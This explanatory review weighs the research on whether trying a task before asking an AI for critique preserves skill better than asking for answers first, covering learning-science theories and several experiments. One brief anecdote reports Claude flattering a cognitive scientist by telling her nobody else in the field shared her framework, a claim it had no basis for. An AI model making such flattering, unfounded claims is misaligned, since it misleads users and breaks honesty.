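# Trying first and then asking AI for critique: does it preserve human skill better than asking for answers?

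## Answer-first and attempt-first use of AI

In answer-first use, a person asks an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for a solution or draft before attempting one. In attempt-first use, the person produces an answer, draft or judgement before seeing anything from the AI. The order could affect skill, because people who hand mental work to a tool, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading, may lose the ability to do that work or never gain it. Common advice is therefore to try first and then ask the AI for criticism.

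Forshaw (2026), in *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I’d invented something new*, describes answer-first use in a job-retraining programme in Los Angeles, where a student would type the teacher's question into ChatGPT and read the reply back word for word. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, lists using AI to solve problem sets without attempting them first among the uses that clearly damage skill, along with generating first drafts without planning.

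The opposite advice, to think before asking AI, now appears in general magazines. In *This Simple Rule Can Keep AI From Doing All Your Thinking*, Haupt (2026) suggests writing down three ideas before opening the chatbot. Digital Learning Lab's *Think First*, by researchers who study AI in writing courses, gives the rule as "Think first. Then decide if and how AI should help." One reason they give is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

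### Three practices in one piece of advice

Advice of this kind tends to combine three practices that a person could adopt separately: attempting a task before consulting AI, questioning both one's prompts and the AI's responses, and retesting oneself later without the AI. For example, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) recommends all three to trainee surgeons.

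Forshaw, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, sketched her own framework for teaching teams to use AI and uploaded a photograph of it to Claude, which replied that nobody else in the field was doing the same. She believed this for about five minutes, until she wondered how Claude could know, since it had not surveyed the field. Making the sketch entirely by herself before consulting Claude had not protected her from the flattery.

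People who ask AI for answers first can still question those answers and test themselves later. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a student who works through a solution the AI suggested, explains the principle behind it and tries that principle on an unfamiliar problem, but never attempts the original problem alone. Someone can also use AI answer-first all week and then, on Friday, test what they can do without it.

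Learners can question their own requests as well as the AI's replies. They can ask for a hint, a verdict or a full solution, and that choice largely determines how much work is left for them. The Digital Learning Lab researchers add that a first prompt nearly always omits something the person knows and the AI does not, such as a 15-minute limit on a class activity.

If people who follow the whole bundle end up more skilled, the result does not reveal which practice was responsible.

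### One fraction problem, worked four ways

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults they recruited online to solve (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The subtraction comes first and needs a common denominator, so 1/2 becomes 4/8, and 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8. Multiplying by 5/6 gives 15/48, or 5/16.

Suppose a learner subtracts the numerators and denominators separately. The bracket becomes (7 − 1)/(8 − 2) = 6/6 = 1, and the final answer is 5/6. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, treating numerators and denominators as separate whole numbers was the most common error. When adding or subtracting fractions with different denominators, 62% of fourth-graders made it, and 22% still did in Grade 6.

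In **answer-first** use, the learner asks for the answer, receives 5/16 and copies it. Typing "answer?" was enough because Liu and colleagues had loaded each problem and its solution into the AI beforehand. The learner still believes the mistaken rule about tops and bottoms, because nothing has exposed it.

In the **generate-then-critique** workflow, the person attempts the problem, the AI comments, and the person revises. Here the learner works the problem, gets 5/6 and shows the AI the working. The AI replies only that the subtraction is wrong, since taking a half away from 7/8 cannot leave 1. The learner still has to see why the method failed, find a common denominator, redo the bracket and carry the new value through.

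**Attempt, then correction.** The learner again arrives at 5/6, but this time the AI returns the full working, ending in 5/16. The learner has chosen a method and carried it out, and can now compare the two versions to find the line where they differ. That comparison takes mental effort, but a learner in a hurry can skip it, glance at 5/16 and move on.

**AI answer, then questions.** The learner reads the AI's working and asks why 1/2 became 4/8, or whether they can subtract the numerators and denominators separately. The second question would expose the mistaken rule at once, but the learner has to suspect the rule before asking about it, and has not yet seen it fail.

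| Mental step | Answer-first | Attempt, then critique | Attempt, then correction | AI answer, then questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | AI | Learner | Learner | AI |
| First calculation | AI | Learner | Learner | AI |
| Finding the error | No error appears | AI points to it; learner works out the cause | Learner, if they compare the versions | No error appears |
| Repairing the subtraction | Not needed | Learner | AI | Not needed |
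| Understanding why 1/2 becomes 4/8 | Learner can skip it | Learner needs it for the repair | Learner can skip it | Learner asks, AI explains |

How much reasoning people do themselves may matter more for their skills than whether they use AI at all. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles and found that skill growth was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they kept doing than to how often they asked for help.

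### Critique and correction

In practice, people mix requests for critique, which leave them to fix the problems, with requests for correction, which supply the fix. In One Useful Thing's *Against "Brain Damage"*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school describes writing a complete draft of each post himself. He then asks several AI models where a reader might find it unclear, which is mostly a request for critique, although he also asks how to clarify the text. When he dislikes how a passage ends, he asks for 20 alternative endings, which is a request for correction. Both steps come after his own attempt, so the label "attempt-first" does not show how much of the revising he does himself.

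Research on feedback uses different categories. *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), uses "corrective feedback" to mean saying whether an answer is right or wrong and giving the correct one.

Older studies of feedback without AI give some reason to doubt that critique teaches more than correction just because it leaves the learner more to do. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on testing, concludes that telling people only whether they were right brings little or no benefit, while showing them the correct answer helps. In most of the studies it covers, adding an explanation brought no further benefit. *Supporting comprehension* describes an experiment in which students took practice tests on a text and then saw no feedback, the correct answers, or the answers with explanations.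 Their later comprehension was about the same in all three conditions. They spent an average of less than 20 seconds on each feedback screen, so perhaps few of them did much with the feedback.

None of these studies tested the kind of critique in the fraction example, which does much more than say whether the answer is right: it locates the error and gives a reason to doubt the result. But a learner who doesn't know what a common denominator is will get little from hearing that the subtraction is wrong, and a worked correction may help that learner more.

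### What "preserving skill" can mean

Assisted performance, meaning how well someone does while the AI is available, is the easiest thing to measure. On the fraction problem it is almost useless as a sign of skill, because anyone who can copy 5/16 scores full marks. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised maths with a chatbot that gave answers scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

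In an unaided test, people work without the AI. The fraction learner might be asked to solve (5/6 − 1/4) × 2/3, where the right answer is 7/18 and the mistaken rule gives 4/3. An immediate test comes right after practice, and a delayed one comes a day or more later. People can remember a procedure for ten minutes but forget it by the following week. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately, and they say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days.

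Transfer is the use of a skill on a new kind of problem. For example, a tank is three-quarters full, and someone draws off a third of a tank and then uses two-fifths of what remains. To find how much they used, which is a sixth of a tank, a student has to recognize without being told that the problem requires subtracting fractions and then multiplying. Many tests are much closer to the practice problems. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, one of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem.

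How well people judge their own ability also determines whether they seek help when they need it. Researchers measure this by subtracting a person's actual performance from their own estimate. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. In *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor*, Pearl, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave 685 American adults 24 fraction problems. The adults were underconfident, getting 67% right on average but estimating afterwards that they had got 57%. Pearl, Thompson and colleagues note that students are more often overconfident, and cite earlier work in which students who made whole-number errors like the one above were about 79% confident in their answers.

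AI can make people worse at judging their own performance even while it raises their scores. Forshaw cites an Aalto University study in which people used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Their performance improved, but they overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most.

### Keeping a skill and building one

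An accountant who has subtracted fractions for twenty years can lose the skill by relying on a chatbot, which is called deskilling. A schoolchild who relies on one before learning to subtract fractions can fail to acquire the skill at all, which medical educators have begun to call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, where a person learns a distorted version of the skill from wrong AI output. Mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

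Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who use AI can lose skills, or fail to develop them, without noticing. Someone who keeps doing a task with AI sees good results every day and may take them as proof of their own ability, whereas someone who gives up the task altogether knows they are out of practice. They cite airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with the autopilot on. When researchers tested these pilots without it, their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. The pilots had become much worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

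Evidence that people lose skills they already have does not automatically show that AI stops new skills from forming, or the reverse. To show that somebody has lost a skill, a researcher needs a measure of what they could do before, while showing that AI stopped a skill from forming requires similar learners who trained without it. Both kinds of loss can affect the same person, since an experienced professional is a beginner at a case they have never met. The adults in the experiments by Liu and colleagues had presumably met fractions at school, so a session of about 13 minutes was partly revision and partly learning.

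### What a comparison can show

Most of the stronger evidence comes from randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to different ways of working. With enough people, the groups start out alike in ability and motivation, so a later difference between them is probably due to how they worked. The control group is the comparison group, which often doesn't get the treatment.

Researchers often express the difference in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores spread. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had practised with AI solved 57% of the problems on an unaided test, while the control group solved 74%. The SD within the groups was about 38 percentage points, so the 17-point gap is 0.45 SD. For comparison, a gain of half an SD would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 69th percentile.

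That figure was probably too large because, after random assignment, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers, so their group shrank only from 191 to 185, while the control group shrank from 163 to 120 and lost many of its weakest members. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. The groups then lost similar shares of their members, and the gap was smaller, at 0.20 SD.

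Comparisons between people who chose their own way of working are weaker still. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. That gap may partly reflect who chose to ask for hints. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, who had also worked without AI. Since both had practised in much the same way, some of the difference in their scores probably lies in who these people were, although the groups had done about equally well on the short test at the start.

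Comparing a way of using AI with no AI shows whether people would have been better off working alone. People who will use AI anyway need to know which way of using it is better, and that requires a comparison with answer-first use. The trial by Bastani and colleagues allowed both comparisons because it included a further group that practised with a guided tutor, which steered students through the problem. On the exam, Tsipursky reports, these students did about as well as those who had never used AI. The guided tutor therefore brought no detectable gain in skill over no AI, but it avoided the substantial loss seen with the answer-giving chatbot.

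Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer, so their "no AI" control group tried problems first and then saw corrections, without a chatbot. Their result therefore bears on answer-first use more directly than the "no AI" label suggests, but it does not show what an AI critic would have added.

The cleanest test of trying first would give everyone the same AI and vary only when in the task they can use it. A broader comparison is between assistants that leave the reasoning to the person and assistants that take it over. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes the evidence on this broader comparison as limited and mixed, and finds only one randomised trial, in a secondary school, large enough to measure the effect on later unaided performance.

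## Why trying first should help, and when it should not

Psychologists had reasons both for and against trying first long before people could ask a chatbot for an answer. The reasons against it came from experiments in which beginners learned more from studying someone else's solution than from struggling to find their own.

### Producing an answer

People tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested this with pairs of words. A card might give a student a rule ("synonym"), the word "rapid" and the letter f, and the student had to say "fast". Other cards showed "rapid" and "fast" together, and the student read both aloud. The first letter led nearly everyone to the same word, so students could not choose words they found memorable. In all five experiments,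 students remembered the words they had produced better. In the fifth, which used rhyming pairs, they recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

In a recognition test, students did better on the words they had produced but no better on the cues printed beside them. If larger tasks work the same way, a person who plans an essay and has the AI write it will remember the plan better than the text.

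McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, pooled 310 experiments and found that people remembered, on average, 58% of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. This 10-percentage-point advantage grew to 21 points for numbers, such as the answers to sums, and shrank to almost zero for made-up words. The advantage was 16 points when the test came more than a day later, though few experiments waited that long.

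The average may overstate the advantage for someone who does whole tasks with AI. The advantage was only 7 points when one group produced the words and a different group read them. It can also disappear when people produce an entire list and then recall it without cues. According to a passage Matuschak quotes in *Generation effect*, producing each item disturbs people's memory for the order of the list.

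Slamecka and Graf's students also hardly ever produced a wrong word. In the experiments with more errors, students got about 6 or 7% of items wrong, and the researchers left those items out of the scores. The generation effect is therefore about right answers, and it gives no reason to think that the learner who gets 5/6 for the fraction problem gains anything from working it out.

### Recalling something learned earlier

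Retrieval practice means deliberately recalling something one has already studied. In the first of two experiments in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They read one passage twice and the other only once, after which they wrote down everything they could remember from it without finding out what they had missed.

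After five minutes, students remembered 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. After two days, they remembered more of the practised passage, 68% against 54%, and after a week they still did, 56% against 42%.

The gap was larger in a second experiment, with 180 students. Some read a passage about 14 times over four sessions. Others read it three or four times in one session, then spent three sessions recalling it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (83% to 71%) but much less after a week (40% to 61%). They had also been the most confident that they would remember the passage in a week, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those who had practised recall.

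Retrieval practice resembles the generation effect, as Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) point out, but it means recalling a particular thing one has studied, whereas Slamecka and Graf's students only had to find a word they already knew. A programmer who tries to remember a command before asking an AI for it is practising retrieval. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of problem has nothing to retrieve, so this research gives them no reason to try first.

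The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or less successful but improve what people retain. Examples include recalling instead of rereading, spreading practice over several days, and mixing different kinds of problems. An AI that answers immediately removes these difficulties. But a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, and making a task harder does not by itself make people remember more. When McCurdy and colleagues compared easy and hard versions of the same kind of task, the generation effect was about the same size in both.

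### Getting it wrong first

Many people who try before asking an AI will fail, and two lines of research suggest that failure can help. One is pretesting, in which learners answer questions about material they have not yet studied, often wrongly, and then study it. *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) reviews several explanations of why this improves memory, then tries the idea with ChatGPT. A wrong guess may link the question to the right answer. Searching for an answer may bring related knowledge to mind, which gives the new information something to attach to. Or the open question may make learners pay closer attention until they find the answer, in which case they would gain little on what they read afterwards. All of these explanations require the learner to see the right answer eventually.

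The pretesting experiment closest to everyday AI use involved Google searches. According to Akgun and Toker, Giebl and colleagues asked some participants to attempt a challenging problem before searching for the information they needed, and let others search immediately. Those who tried first later remembered more of what they had looked up. The benefit was largest for people who already knew something about the topic.

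Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed a more ambitious version called productive failure, in which students work on a problem they cannot yet solve before a teacher explains the solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 pupils aged 14 and 15 in Singapore who had never been taught standard deviation. One set of classes received a table of the goals three footballers scored in each of 20 years, and had 40 minutes to devise a formula showing which player was the most consistent. Kapur had given the players matching averages and ranges, so the obvious formulas could not separate them. Groups of pupils came up with about six solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation. Their teacher then compared the groups' formulas and taught the standard deviation.

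In the other classes, the same teacher began by explaining the formula through worked examples, with a practice problem after each, and pupils worked on the footballer problem later. On a test the next day, the pupils who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at adapting it to a kind of problem they hadn't been taught. They were no worse at calculating a standard deviation.

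Kapur compared whole classes, so differences between the classes could explain some of this, but *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports the same pattern in two randomised studies. Sinha and Kapur later pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll give the average advantage as 0.36 standard deviations on understanding and transfer, and up to 0.58 where teachers followed the design closely.

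In a World Economic Forum article (2021), Kapur recommends puzzling over a problem first to anyone who wants "ideal learning outcomes". His chapter with Roll is much more restrained, advising teachers to use the method for three to five big ideas a semester and reporting no advantage for procedures and little evidence outside science and mathematics. Tech & Learning's *Study* notes that younger schoolchildren did not get the advantage that older students did.

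The problem also has to allow several approaches, require little calculation and let students see for themselves whether an idea is working. The footballer problem meets these conditions, since anyone can look at the table and form a view of who is erratic. The problem (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 mostly does not, because it is nearly all calculation and has one right answer.

### The case for studying a solution

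The main opposing theory is cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. According to Matuschak's *Sweller, J. (1988). Cognitive load during problem solving*, Sweller saw expertise largely as a stock of schemas, mental patterns that let someone recognise a type of problem and know which moves it needs. For example, a person with the right schema sees two fractions with different denominators and immediately looks for a common denominator.

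A beginner without the schema has to search for a solution by comparing where they are with where they want to be, looking for a step that narrows the gap, and repeating. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe this as a heavy burden on an inexperienced person's working memory. The search may produce the right answer, but it leaves little attention for noticing what kind of problem this was, so the beginner may learn almost nothing from solving it.

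A worked example spares the learner the search for a solution. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) gives one about drawing two balls, without replacement, from a box of three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the probability of drawing red and then white. The solution shows that the first ball is red with probability 3/5, that two of the four remaining balls are then white, and that the answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. The learner can focus entirely on why the second denominator is 4.

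Sweller and Graham Cooper tested the idea on algebra students in 1985. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, when study time was held equal, students who had studied worked examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and with a fifth as many errors. They had no such advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the examples.

The layout of a worked example can cancel its benefit. Atkinson and colleagues describe geometry experiments by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students had to match a written explanation to a separate diagram. Studying these examples was no better than ordinary practice, and students who had solved all the problems themselves were quicker on the test. When the researchers wrote the explanation onto the diagram, the advantage of worked examples returned.

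The comparison also changes when the person solving problems has help. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments with a Cognitive Tutor, software that supports students as they solve problems. They compared the standard version with one that added worked examples and gradually removed steps from them. In the first experiment, students with the examples ended up with about the same skill and understanding in less time, and the second experiment also found a time saving. An AI that comments on each attempt also supports the learner, so worked examples might save time over trying first and then asking for critique, without teaching any more.

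The advantage of worked examples can reverse for people who already know the subject. In a 2001 study, Kalyuga et al. gave some trainees in mechanical trades worked examples and others problems to solve. Inexperienced trainees learned more from the examples and found them less mentally taxing. As trainees gained experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better. Because of this expertise reversal effect, the best order of work depends on the person's experience. Drawing on research into how skills develop, Atkinson et al. similarly argue that examples are most useful while a learner is still solving problems by analogy with earlier ones, and that practice becomes critical when the goal is to perform quickly and automatically.

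Studies of worked examples and productive failure conflict partly because they measured different things, so both sets of results could be true. Worked examples helped students solve problems like the ones they had studied, but the benefit disappeared when the problems changed. Failing first helped with unfamiliar problems but made no difference to routine calculation.

They still disagree about a beginner who meets a new concept. Kapur's pupils, who had never studied standard deviation, spent 40 minutes failing to invent it and understood it better afterwards. Cognitive load theory would predict that the time was wasted. Perhaps the pupils were not complete beginners, since they knew about averages and graphs and had an everyday idea of what a consistent player is. Someone who asks an AI about an area of tax law they have never heard of may have much less to work with.

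### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who design tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this conflict the assistance dilemma. Singh, Brooks and colleagues apply it to AI in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026). They write that too much help weakens people's ability to think and learn independently, while too little can leave them unable to do the task.

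The dilemma describes the problem but leaves open how much help is right. Designers have tried to solve it by giving the most help either at the end or at the start. Productive failure withholds information and then supplies it in full, which Kapur and Roll describe as delaying information instead of choosing between giving and withholding it. Faded worked examples begin with a complete solution and remove steps as the learner improves. A generate-then-critique workflow follows the productive failure pattern on every task. Someone who applied the expertise reversal effect would instead ask the AI for full solutions in the first week of a course and switch to trying first later.

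### Anchoring

Anchoring is a reason to form a view first, separate from any effect on memory. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people and asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant to the question.

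An AI's answer is a far more plausible anchor than a wheel, and people are often right to change their judgement because of it. But when the answer is wrong, seeing it may keep a person from reaching the judgement they would otherwise have made. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's reading has an independent opinion to compare with it. If the two disagree, the doctor knows that at least one of them is mistaken.

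A first opinion can also become an anchor. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may dismiss an AI's correct answer, so forming a view first could reduce overreliance and still lead to worse decisions. Trying first also did not fully offset the harm from inaccuracies in an AI's hints in a study by Singh and colleagues, who asked some data science students to write their own hint about a faulty program before seeing the AI's hint and revising.

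Even where it works, this protection may not build skill. A person could make better decisions for years by writing down a judgement before consulting the AI, without getting any better at making that judgement.

### What the theories predict about AI

None of the founding experiments involved AI, and none compared the options an AI user chooses between. Roediger and Karpicke compared recalling with rereading, which is still a form of study. In Kapur's study, the pupils who received instruction first solved a practice problem after every worked example. Sweller's early research also paired examples with problems for the student to solve. Asking AI for the answer first matches these conditions only if the person studies the solution and then solves a similar problem alone. The worked-example research therefore doesn't support copying an answer such as 5/16 and moving on.

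With that qualification, the theories lead to different advice for different people and tasks.

| Person and task | Order that should work better | Reason | Where the benefit should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner learning a standard procedure | AI's worked solution, then a similar problem alone | Searching for a method overloads working memory | Speed and accuracy on similar problems |
| Beginner meeting a new concept, on a problem with several possible approaches | Disputed: productive failure favours trying first, cognitive load theory favours the solution | Failed attempts may prepare the learner, or may waste effort | Explaining the concept and using it on unfamiliar problems |
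| Someone who learned the material earlier and could forget it | Trying first | Retrieval practice | Tests days later, and possibly not before |
| Experienced person doing familiar work | Trying first | Worked solutions are redundant, and retrieval maintains memory | Later work without AI |
| Anyone judging a case the AI may get wrong | Own judgement first | Anchoring | The decision itself, immediately |

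The right feedback after an attempt should also depend on what the person already knows. Roediger and Karpicke's students gained from recall without any feedback, but they had just read the passage and could remember about 70% of it. An experienced accountant who makes a careless mistake in a fraction calculation also knows the material already, so pointing out where the mistake is should be enough.

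Beginners need more than a critique that only points to the error. Pretesting depends on their seeing the right answer, and productive failure depends on a full explanation, preferably one that starts from what they tried. A correction that works through the learner's attempt and shows why it fails would be closer to what Kapur's teacher did.

The timing of the test matters most for retrieval practice. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, people who reread the material did better than those who practised recalling it when tested after five minutes, but much worse after a week. An experiment that tests people straight after they use AI could therefore miss a benefit of trying first, or even find a disadvantage that would later reverse. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that people who had practised with AI did worse within minutes, possibly because Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders had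 gone over the material many times, whereas a person who copies an AI's answer may not have studied anything. People who read the AI's explanations carefully might do well on the same immediate test and then forget most of what they read by the following week.

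## Experiments that make learners try or read before AI help

Four research teams have randomly assigned people to get AI help either early or only after trying or reading. Two teams found that people who tried first did better on a later test without AI. A third found that students who had to read for ten minutes before using an AI tutor did slightly worse than students who had it throughout. The fourth found that people who tried first produced the best work, but it had too few test results to tell whether they also learned more.

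### Trying before seeing the solution

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 1,200 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants practised maths problems like those in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and then answered similar new questions without help.

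Three groups tried each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, and three saw the answer before trying the problem. In each set of three, one group saw only the answer. Another also read an explanation by GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The third also read an explanation by GPT-4, but one written after the researchers told it to act as a tutor and teach easy-to-remember strategies.

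EdTech Evolved, a blog with a commercial interest in classroom AI, reprints those instructions in its *Research Roundup*. For two numbers that add up to 40 and differ by 6, the instructions suggest starting with half the sum, 20, and then adding and subtracting half the difference to get 23 and 17. GPT-4's ordinary explanations could be harder to use. In a presentation of his work with Kumar and colleagues, Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research showed one that relied on a correct but obscure formula.

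People who tried first did better on the test, whichever kind of help they received. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the scores in *LLMs4All*, a review of language models across academic subjects, as roughly 65–70% for people who tried first and then read an explanation, and 50–60% for people who saw the answer first. Explanations also helped more than answers alone, even when people read them before trying the problem. Tutor-style explanations may have worked slightly better than ordinary ones, but the evidence was weak.

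This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of order, because people in both orders saw the same answers and explanations. Part of the benefit did not depend on AI, since trying first also helped people who saw only the correct answer, as students do when they check the back of a textbook.

Two features of the experiment may explain why its result was the opposite of what one might expect if beginners learn best from worked examples. These adults had probably encountered averages and simple equations at school, so trying first gave them a chance to recall something. Those who saw the solution first then had to try the same problem, whereas worked-example lessons usually follow the example with a new one.

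The explanations seem to have worked by teaching people a method. According to EdTech Evolved, about half of the people who read an explanation used its strategy on the test. Among those who saw only answers, 72% guessed or used some other strategy.

In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. They may have learned a sound method despite the errors. For example, an explanation that gave half of 40 as 25 would end with 28 and 22, but would still show the reader how to halve the sum, then add and subtract half the difference. An explanation that used the wrong method throughout could harm learning much more.

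Each person practised on two problems, played a game for one minute and then took a test of only two multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspected that some people had found ways to pick the right option without learning the maths. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* adds that no group read an ordinary textbook explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations helped because they came from an AI.

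The people who tried first also received a correction instead of a critique, so the experiment supports trying before reading a solution but does not test asking for a critique after trying.

Akgun and Toker found a much larger advantage in a university statistics course. Students first learned the one-way chi-square test, which checks whether a set of counts fits an expected pattern. For example, a company might expect half of its employees' passwords to be strong. In the next class, the students had to find out whether password strength varied between departments, which requires a two-way test they had not been taught.

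The main new idea is that the expected counts come from the table of results. Suppose 50 of 200 passwords belong to the finance department, and 80 of the 200 are strong. If department made no difference, finance should have 50 × 80/200 = 20 strong passwords. A student who knew only the one-way test might split the 50 evenly between strong and weak and expect 25 strong passwords.

Some students had to answer five questions about the problem, including how to calculate the expected counts, before they could open ChatGPT. The others could open it immediately but still had to answer comprehension questions in their own words, and the researchers checked their chats for copying. This comparison group was therefore using AI fairly carefully.

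On a final test about a different scenario, the 29 students who had tried first averaged 92%, while the 31 who had gone straight to ChatGPT averaged 79%. The gap was 1.54 standard deviations, more than four times the average advantage of productive failure. If the effect were really that large, a typical student who tried first would outscore about 94% of those who did not.

The true effect could well be smaller. The researchers removed students in the try-first group who left the five questions unanswered, but the other group had no such requirement. This may have widened the gap between the groups, as exclusions may also have done in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues. Students also learned from the questions which ideas to look for when they opened ChatGPT, so some of the benefit may have come from reading good questions rather than trying to answer them.

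In Akgun and Toker's next experiment, the following semester, another group answered the same five questions before using ChatGPT and took the same final test. They averaged 86%, 7 points above the earlier students who had gone straight to ChatGPT. The original gap was 13 points. This comparison is a rough check because the two semesters' students may have differed, although they had scored about the same on a test of the earlier material.

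### Reading before asking

Before collecting any data for *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) registered a prediction that students would learn more if they had to read for a while before using an AI tutor. The results went in the opposite direction.

In a laboratory in Berlin, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had a tutor based on GPT-4 the whole time, and the rest got the tutor after 10 minutes with the text alone. Afterwards, everyone took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, earning €0.25 for each correct answer.

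Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. All these figures adjust for each student's score on an earlier test, taken after studying a different extract without AI.

The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD in favor of having the tutor from the start (p = 0.066). If waiting made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5 in 100, so the experiment does not establish that having the tutor from the start is better. But it is quite strong evidence against the original prediction. The results are compatible with anything from almost no difference to an advantage of about 0.4 SD for having the tutor from the start, so any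 benefit from waiting is probably very small.

Fischer and colleagues think that waiting interrupted the students' learning. Students with full access could ask about a confusing passage as soon as they reached it, and they used the tutor more as the session went on. Students who had to wait may have built up a backlog of questions, since they sent a burst of messages when the tutor became available and then fewer and fewer.

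The messages offer only modest support for this explanation. Students who had to wait sent 7.0 messages on average and the others sent 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The delayed group sent more messages per minute of access, which Fischer and colleagues emphasise, but this is because they sent a similar number in 15 minutes instead of 25. Students with full access also seemed to ask for more summaries and memory aids and fewer explanations of concepts. If that difference was real, it does not suggest that they used the tutor more thoughtfully.

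A simpler explanation is that the delayed group had less time with the tutor. If the tutor's benefit was proportional to the minutes available, 15 minutes would have produced a benefit of about 0.20 SD, which this experiment was too small to distinguish from the 0.13 SD it found. However, the delayed group sent at least as many messages as the others, so losing those ten minutes may have made little difference. To separate the effect of delay from that of lost time, researchers could give another group the tutor for the first 15 minutes and only the text for the last 10.

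Students also had nothing to do during the ten-minute wait except read, just like the text-only group. They had no questions to answer, and they could not take notes or highlight the text in the software. The usual reasons for trying first hardly apply to them, because they did not have to recall anything or commit to an answer.

Students with full access read for an average of 5.7 minutes before sending their first message, compared with 11.2 minutes for those who had to wait. The experiment therefore compared a short period of reading that students chose with a longer one that the researchers imposed, and the full-access group did not behave much like people who ask AI for answers first. Students did not see the test questions while studying, so they could not ask the tutor to answer them. The tutor could only help with the reading, whereas a chatbot that solves a maths exercise can do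 the whole task for the student.

Students in Fischer and colleagues' study thought people should read before using the tutor. The text-only group recommended about 17 minutes of reading, and the tutor groups about 15 and a half. Students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test more than the text-only group did, and were about as confident in their results as those with full access. If the researchers had relied on students' opinions, they might have concluded that the delay worked.

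The tutor seemed to help most when students had done badly on the earlier test or said they rarely procrastinated. Fischer and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they had too few students to test them properly. The patterns also come from combining the two tutor groups and comparing them with the text-only group, so they do not show which students would benefit from waiting.

### Delaying AI and requiring an attempt

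Waiting to use AI and attempting the task often happen together, but people can do either without the other. Someone who reads a contract for ten minutes before opening a chatbot has only delayed using AI. They would be making an attempt if they wrote down which clause looks riskiest and why.

Trying a problem first can expose a gap in a person's knowledge that they would not notice while reading. In Akgun and Toker's first experiment, a student who could not explain how to calculate the expected counts knew what to look for in ChatGPT's answer. A student in Berlin, by contrast, could read about an economic idea for ten minutes and feel that it made sense without finding out whether they could use it.

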